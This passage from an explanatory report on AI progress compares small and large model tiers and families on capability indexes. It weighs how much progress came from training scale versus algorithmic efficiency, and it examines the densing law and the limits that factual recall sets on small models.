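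These comparisons have other weaknesses. The companies keep the sizes of these tiers secret, so "small" here means cheaper. None of the small tiers is an on-device model, since customers can use them only through the companies' servers.

Reasoning effort also confounds the comparison. Users can set how long many current models reason before answering, and longer reasoning tends to raise scores. Epoch AI gives each model one ECI score for all its settings. For example, it lists the same score for Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning, with limits of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 reasoning tokens, and at maximum effort. If a larger share of one tier's results comes from high-effort runs, the gap between tiers partly reflects effort.

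A higher effort setting can make up for a tenfold difference in size. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 50 at maximum effort. Kimi K3, which has ten times as many parameters, scored no higher at low effort. V4 Flash also cost about a tenth as much per task.

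### Families whose sizes are public

Open-weight model families avoid the problem of undisclosed sizes. The family with the most sizes in Epoch AI's data is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which came out in six sizes between September and November 2024. Each larger model scored higher, from 87.3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 119.2 at 32 billion. The returns diminished quickly, as scaling laws would suggest. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters added 15 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 3.

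The next table compares the smallest and largest scored models in five other families. The last column shows how many points a tenfold increase in total parameters would add, calculated by dividing the score gap by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio.

| Family | Small model | Large model | Gap | Points per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7 billion: 98.4 (89.3–105.2) | 70 billion: 113.6 (106.0–117.5) | 15.2 | 15 |
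| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8 billion: 115.4 (104.2–121.4) | 405 billion: 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 13.6 | 8 |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | 20 billion: 136.8 (127.5–139.4) | 120 billion: 140.7 (135.9–143.5) | 3.9 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (February 2026) | 35 billion: 144.0 (140.9–146.0) | 397 billion: 147.2 (145.1–148.2) | 3.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 (summer 2026 updates) | 284 billion: 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 1.6 trillion: 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 0.8 | 1 |

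The larger model leads in every family, but its lead for a given size ratio has shrunk a lot. The figures are rough because the intervals are wide, ECI points may not be quite comparable at different levels, and the DeepSeek row assumes that the updated models kept their original sizes. The last three families are mixtures of experts, which leave many of the added parameters idle for any one token. That explains only part of the decline, since a tenfold increase in active parameters still adds only about 4 points for Qwen 3.5 and between 1 and 2 for DeepSeek V4.

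The smaller Qwen 3.5 model would fit on a top gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, while the larger one needs a server. The two are 3.2 points apart, but the larger model was not at the frontier. GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 three weeks earlier, about 12 points above the smaller Qwen model. The gap within a family can therefore be much smaller than the gap to the best model available.

### What GPT-4.5 gained from its size

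GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known example of disappointing results from scaling up a model. OpenAI never published its size, but its price suggests that it was very large. According to the page *GPT 4.5*, it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 10 times as much for output tokens.

For that, customers got a model that scored 137.6 (134.9–139.4), the best at the time among models without reasoning. It was about 8 points above the GPT-4o of three months earlier, which was more than a year's progress for such models. However, OpenAI already sold o3-mini, a small reasoning model that scored 141.5 and, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cost a fiftieth as much. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller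 Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Within a month and a half of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw it.

*Pre-training isn't dead* tests whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as its extra pretraining compute (the compute for the initial training on text) would predict. The article fits a trend of benchmark scores against pretraining compute across eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so methods presumably changed little between them. The article then extends the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicts, or better. The article attributes the disappointment with GPT-4.5 to how much GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the first reasoning models had already improved on GPT-4. The test can't fully separate the effect of size from that of better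 fine-tuning, because outsiders have no access to GPT-4.5 as it was before fine-tuning.

GPT-4.5 compares much less favorably with Kimi K2. According to the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, Kimi K2's pretraining took 100 to 200 times less compute than GPT-4.5's, or 70 to 140 times less after adjusting for Kimi K2's sparser design and overtraining. Yet Kimi K2, which is not a reasoning model, scored 140.6 (137.4–142.4) in July 2025, 3 points above GPT-4.5. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the four and a half months between the two models would explain only about a twofold reduction in compute.

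Both findings can be true. Judging by Meta's models, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from ten times the pretraining compute, but other developers had found ways to get the same improvement with far less compute.

### GPT-5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Every GPT before GPT-5 used more training compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Even so, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

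The savings came from post-training, which covers everything after the initial training on text, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

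OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers expected a GPT-5, and that it also lacked the compute for experiments and the post-training data. The comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

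The model with the most training compute is not always the best. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Grok 4, released a month earlier, used almost eight times as much. GPT-5 still scored 3 points higher. Both compute figures are speculative, so the true ratio could be very different. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

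Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and that further growth would then require much larger training budgets. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, but too little data on closed models is public to check whether it used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Llama 4 Behemoth was a clearer failure. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still being trained, as the largest model of the Llama 4 family, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. It used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly outperform other companies' best models on benchmarks. Meta never released it, and the next Meta models in Epoch AI's data belong to a new series, Muse Spark. Comparisons of products on sale leave out unreleased models like Behemoth.

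### Hooker's argument against scaling

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found more and more large models scoring below the best model with under 13 billion parameters. Over two years, the best small models' average score rose from 38.6% to 77.2% with no change in their size.

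Hooker credits cleaner training data, distillation, fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences, step-by-step reasoning, and tools such as search. Most of these add little or no training compute. Hooker also explains that adding parameters is an inefficient way to improve performance, because models learn common patterns early and easily, and the extra parameters help mostly with rare patterns, which make up a small part of the data. A new architecture could also make today's scaling trends irrelevant. A later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's pretraining loss, while performance on actual tasks often changes irregularly.

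One objection to Hooker's examples is that the small models are newer. Llama 3 8B came out seven months after Falcon 180B, and it scored 6 points lower on the ECI than Llama 3 70B, which Meta released the same day. But age can't explain everything, because Mistral 7B came out three weeks after Falcon 180B and scored about the same (111.8 against 111.7) with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. A separate problem with the leaderboard trend is that part of the gain came from overtraining, which increases compute without adding parameters.

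The main reply to Hooker is that efficient methods also improve large models, sometimes more than small ones. *RM-R1* (2025) used one training procedure to teach models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reason before judging other models' answers. The larger models improved more. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studied a method that adds parameters during training. The method saves more compute relative to ordinary training as scale increases, and the trend held in a test run with eight times the compute of any run used to fit it. By contrast, switching to a better-filtered dataset helped by the same factor at every scale.

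OpenAI's tiers also fit the reply. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the smallest tier gained 5.2 points, the middle tier 3.4 and the largest 6.5. Hooker's examples therefore don't show that size has stopped helping. The reply has less support on how much size still helps. In the open-weight families, a model ten times larger used to score about 15 points higher and now scores 1 to 3 points higher, which suggests that recent methods have helped small models more.

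### The newest model families

OpenAI's releases in the fall of 2026 show how quickly the gap between tiers can change. GPT-6 Astra, the larger tier, came out in early September and scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The cheaper GPT-6 Sol followed later that month, 5 points behind Astra. Seven days later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was only 1 point behind Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026).

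In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, and it scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, so the gap between Sol and Astra was again 5 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the new Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

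The gap also depends on the test. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On Artificial Analysis's robotics test, the two models scored 78 and 79.

GPT‑6.2 Sol is presumably smaller than GPT‑6.2 Astra, based on its price. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists Sol at $10 per million output tokens and Astra at $40. The names don't indicate relative size, because Sol was the largest tier in the GPT-5.6 family, where it cost $20.

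Newsroom America reports that many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model. Raffel (2026) argues in *When will language models be good enough?* that this kind of choice will become more common, because many tasks no longer benefit much from a better model. In Raffel's example, a programmer asked Claude Fable to fix a simple interface bug. The model built a custom framework to run the app and take screenshots, then changed two lines of code.

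## Estimates of how much progress came from scale and how much from efficiency

Comparing models from the same date cannot explain why the frontier keeps rising. Developers have used more training compute every year and got more out of each operation, and a new model usually benefits from both. Researchers need a common unit to compare the two contributions.

### Effective compute

A model's effective compute is the amount of compute needed to match it using an earlier model's methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, so its effective compute, measured against GPT-3, is much larger than the compute used to train it. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. Anson Ho, who compares these two models in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of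 AI progress* (2026), infers that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Researchers call this growth algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name because it includes better training data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so the two contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and scale accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of that growth. If efficiency grows sixfold, scale's share is log 5 / log 30, or 47%. By this measure, scale contributes more than efficiency only if efficiency grows less than fivefold a year.

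### Estimates from regressions

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison of old and new models can't tell the two apart. A regression tries to do so by fitting a formula such as this one to many models at once:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when a developer only adds compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The yearly rise in b divided by k gives the logarithm of the extra compute that would have brought the same improvement. The method works only if the data include exceptions to the trend of newer models using more compute, such as old models with a lot of compute or new ones with little.

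The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and training token counts for more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. They concluded that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's summary of the paper attributes 60–95% of the gains to more compute and data, and 5–40% to algorithms.

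The figure is more uncertain than its frequent use suggests. An early version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, but the published version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute have better or worse methods than the rest, some of that difference ends up in k and distorts the result. Parker Whitfill argued that growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated, and Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

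In the "Rosetta Stone" paper, Ho and colleagues used a capability score based on 38 benchmarks, an early form of the ECI on a different scale. To estimate k, they compared only models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power of 1.77 is about 6, which gives the sixfold yearly fall.

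This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from twelve models from one company. If k is estimated from Llama 2 alone, efficiency grows fourfold a year and scale accounts for 54% of the growth in effective compute. If it is estimated from Llama 3.1, efficiency grows 20-fold a year and scale's share falls to 35%. Added compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the general improvement is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not find out why that family was different.

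By 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training. The table shows what each estimate implies if compute grows fivefold.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Scale's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 59% (28–80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 47% (29–100%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 41% (29–70%) |

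The central estimates fall on both sides of the fivefold threshold, and every interval includes it, so the estimates neither clearly support nor rule out Epoch AI's statement that scale dominates.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a larger role for scale at the frontier, using a regression on many more models, 809 in all, released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression let each developer have its own level of efficiency, which partly answers Whitfill's objection. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Yet the study attributed most of the best models' scores to compute, with the share rising from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the data at the start of the period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best at the end.

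Those percentages probably overstate the role of scale. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B, so the data start well behind the frontier. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, which over two and a half years is about 30-fold a year. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, it would have grown only 56-fold.

They found that efficiency played a much larger role below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

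### Catch-up progress

Such figures measure catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability another model has already reached. Aaron Scher estimated it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Scher found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate the yearly fall. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

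The slopes range from about twofold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold a year at 45. The slope at 45 is so steep because Grok 3 set the starting point with a very large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. That difference in compute is too large to be explained by a week of improvement in methods.

One critic argued that such unstable results make the method unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, caused them. Scher reran the analysis without those models and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection about them. Scher agreed that the exact number is very uncertain, and personally estimated 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. But most of the results were still well above threefold, and the critic accepted that threefold is too low for catch-up.

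Another objection is that developers can tune later models to existing benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both make newer models look more efficient than they are. Scher accepted these limitations but disagreed with the critic about reasoning. Newer models are more likely to reason at length, and Scher counts this as progress like any other. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability but no longer is, because reasoning moves costs from training to use.

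In Scher's own example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took about one-eleventh as much compute to train. But it needed about seven times as many tokens to answer the questions in the index, which means a longer wait on a laptop. Running the test cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40, though this ratio is rough because token prices vary a lot between providers.

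Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher expected that a year later a model could reach 65 with about 20 times less training compute, and the critic expected about 13 times less. These forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index. GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but scores only 62 on the current version.

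The calculation of shares concerns how far better methods have moved the frontier, while catch-up measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Putting a catch-up rate into the calculation would cut scale's share to 37% at 16-fold, or 28% at 60-fold. But a follower can train on the leading model's outputs, and the compute that went into the leading model doesn't count toward the follower's total. Scher deliberately includes models trained this way because followers do have this help, but a developer at the frontier can't expect the same saving because it has no better model to learn from.

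Catch-up also starts from models whose developers wanted to be first and may have used far more compute than necessary. The fivefold growth in compute applies to the largest training runs, and the catch-up rate to those that used the least compute. Combining the two rates would imply that effective compute at the frontier grows up to 300-fold a year. At 300-fold, with the average slope from the Llama families, frontier capability would rise by 0.96 points a year on the "Rosetta Stone" scale, whereas Ho and colleagues measured 0.55.

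### The falling price of a given score

Prices offer another way to measure efficiency without relying on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, they fitted a trend in the price of reaching a given score, including only models that improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. They summarize this as a five- to tenfold fall each year.

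A lower price can come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware or smaller profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, the paper used open-weight models. Any company can offer these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. The paper then removed the effect of hardware, whose cost for a given performance falls by about 30% a year, and treated the rest of the price decline as algorithmic progress. The percentages below are shares on a logarithmic scale.

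| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold (21%) | 1.4-fold (15%) |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |

The two tests give very similar estimates for algorithms but different ones for competition. However, the 90% intervals for the algorithmic estimates are wide, running from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. The difference between open and closed models may also be partly technical, in which case the competition row includes some algorithmic progress. The result holds only for models that set a new record for price or accuracy. Among all open-weight models, the price of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell no faster than hardware costs.

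Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the top score range and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Meanwhile, the total cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings to offer larger models that reason for longer.

The factor of three concerns the cost of running a model, so it does not confirm the 2024 estimate, which concerns the compute needed to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the cost is falling mainly because ever better frontier models are being distilled into small ones. If that is right, small models keep improving partly because frontier models keep getting bigger, and this measure of efficiency includes some gains from scale.

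### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models' algorithms don't look that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies.

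They began with a small transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all language models now use. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word positions, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

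Published estimates for improvements not tested in the study give further factors of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying by these brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their proposed explanation is that some efficiency gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a modern transformer and one with 2017 components improved at about the same rate as compute grew, so the newer components helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

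The move from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also matters more at scale, because at small budgets the wrong balance between size and data costs little. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the growing penalty from the two laws instead of measuring it. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, gave these results:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share on a log scale |
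|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's law | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

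A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which algorithm it is measured against. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would appear to grow by about 40% a year, even if nobody had improved the algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all relative to dense transformers, over which the models' advantage is always twofold.

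The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table extends their trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would greatly change the 352-fold figure, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The study also stops in 2023, includes no experiments on data and leaves out reasoning. Its total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000.

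Other evidence also suggests that efficiency grows slowly in small training runs. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyzed a public contest to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. With the data held constant, efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) found almost the same rate when the data also changed. The researchers combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they brought only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, so these gains overlap too. The larger gain from data supports Beren's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). But careful filtering may help small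 models most, because they have less room for low-quality text. Its efficiency gain would then shrink as models grow.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets have benefited far more from algorithmic progress than small ones have. The gains in their analysis depend on training compute rather than model size, and a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. LFM2.5-350M is small enough for a phone, but its training took more compute than the level used in the table. The result applies only loosely to overtrained models, because the calculation assumes the best balance of model size and data for each compute budget, and an overtrained model uses more data than that. Still, a wealthy company can give an on-device model gains from algorithmic progress that a university lab could not.

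### How far scale and efficiency can be separated

If some improvements work only at large scale, part of the progress can't be credited to scale or efficiency alone. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, whose advantage would have stayed modest at smaller scale.

In a rough calculation, this shared part is about a quarter of the total. Suppose effective compute for pretraining grows 15-fold a year, with fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. If methods stayed the same, it would grow fivefold, which is 59% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stayed at the small scale of the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, it would grow 1.57-fold, or 17% of the total. The remaining 24% requires both more compute and better methods. Scale's share is therefore 59% if the shared part counts as efficiency and 83% if it counts as scale.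 The exact split is uncertain because the inputs come from studies with different tests and periods, but more precise data would not settle whether to count the shared part as scale or efficiency.

Scale probably contributed more than efficiency to pretraining progress up to 2023, however the gains are counted. For the years since, the higher estimates of six- or tenfold would put efficiency ahead if it is credited with the progress it shares with scale. These estimates include some gains from post-training, for which few developers publish compute figures, and nobody has measured how much of those gains depends on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude. With estimates that far apart, the claim that scale has contributed more is plausible but unproven for current models.

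## Capability per parameter and the limits set by factual knowledge

A laptop model has to fit in the laptop's memory, however much training compute its developer can afford. Capability per parameter therefore matters more for on-device models than capability per unit of training compute. Per parameter, small models have improved very quickly at reasoning, mathematics and coding, but hardly at all at factual recall.

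### How the densing law measures capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure now known as capability density:

capability density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

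Xiao and colleagues trained only six reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the models' loss on worked answers to test questions. Models this small mostly score near chance on the tests, so the researchers used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 series to relate loss to scores, fitting an S-shaped curve. To find a model's effective size, they convert its score to a loss and that loss to a size, assuming that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

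Sun Maosong's team measured the density of 29 open-weight models, before any fine-tuning, using five tests of exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A line fitted to the highest density at each date showed it doubling every 3.3 months. The version published in November 2025 covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

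### What the law implies for GPT-4's level

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the model size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year, or 1,250-fold in three years. GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters should have matched it by March 2026. This assumes GPT-4 matched the density of the best open-weight models of its time. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model would take 0.7 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

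Over short periods, real models have shrunk at roughly this rate. Xiao and colleagues cite MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which matched Mistral 7B four months later with 35% of the parameters, slightly better than the law predicts. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with 42% of the parameters, while the law predicts 23%. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists Gemma 4 26B A4B at 14 gigabytes with a score of 31. GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 model, scores 23 and takes up 57 gigabytes at the same precision.

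Hugging Face also reports that the best Intelligence Index score on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, and calls this a doubling every 10.7 months. That figure can't be compared with the densing law, because doubling a test score is not the same as halving a model's size.

None of these comparisons comes near a factor of 1,250. The law implies that 5.8 billion parameters were enough to match GPT-4 in August 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released that month, is more than three times that size. But it scored about 7 points higher on the ECI than the late-2024 version of GPT-4o, which was better than GPT-4, so a smaller model could probably have matched GPT-4. However, the smaller a model is, the more points it loses when it is shrunk further, as the Qwen2.5-Coder family showed. A model with several billion parameters could plausibly match GPT-4 on reasoning tests, but the claim that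 1.4 billion would be enough remains an extrapolation.

### Reasons to doubt the rate

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, overtraining a model raises its measured density. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law simply reflects the growing amount of compute used to train small models.

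The amount of training data alone probably can't explain the more than 30-fold gain in density that Xiao and colleagues measured. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 18 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is a 2.3-fold gain in density.

*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) proposes that density rises by a constant factor each time compute doubles, because many parameters in an undertrained large model store nothing useful. The paper links the growth in compute to Moore's law. But if compute doubled only every two years, density would have to rise more than 100-fold with each doubling of compute to keep up with the densing law.

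Better data can't be the whole explanation either. Xiao and colleagues trained their reference models on MiniCPM-3-4B's training data, yet MiniCPM-3-4B still has a density of about 3. Longer training and errors in extrapolating from reference models with fewer than 1 billion parameters may each explain part of this.

Some of the gain also comes from developers preparing their models for the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this preparation, such as adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data, from cheating by training on leaked test questions. To remove the advantage, they fine-tuned old and new models on the same task-related data. They found that newer models then scored no higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute. MMLU is one of the five tests on which the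 densing law is based, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models are over-optimized for benchmarks.

Choosing the best model at each date makes this worse, because the model best prepared for the tests is likely to set the record. Luck can also raise the record. If methods never improved and measured densities varied at random, typically by a factor of two, the record after 29 models would still be about four times the typical density. That is too little to explain a 30-fold rise, but enough to make the doubling time look shorter than it is.

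### Facts take up space

Better methods may let a model reason well with fewer parameters, but the model still has to store facts it can't work out, such as the founding year of an obscure university. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since there are some 500 plausible years. Estimates of how much a model can store range from about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so each founding year takes 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters could hold at most 350 to 630 megabytes of facts, even if it stored nothing else.

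To measure this, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions, which range from the composer of the ballet *Giselle* to the research field of little-known computer scientists. The questions are split into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six models of increasing size can answer them. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that can answer it, and the last tier holds the questions that none could answer.

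In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li fitted the scores of 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 92% of the variation in scores. In a revised version with 93 models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

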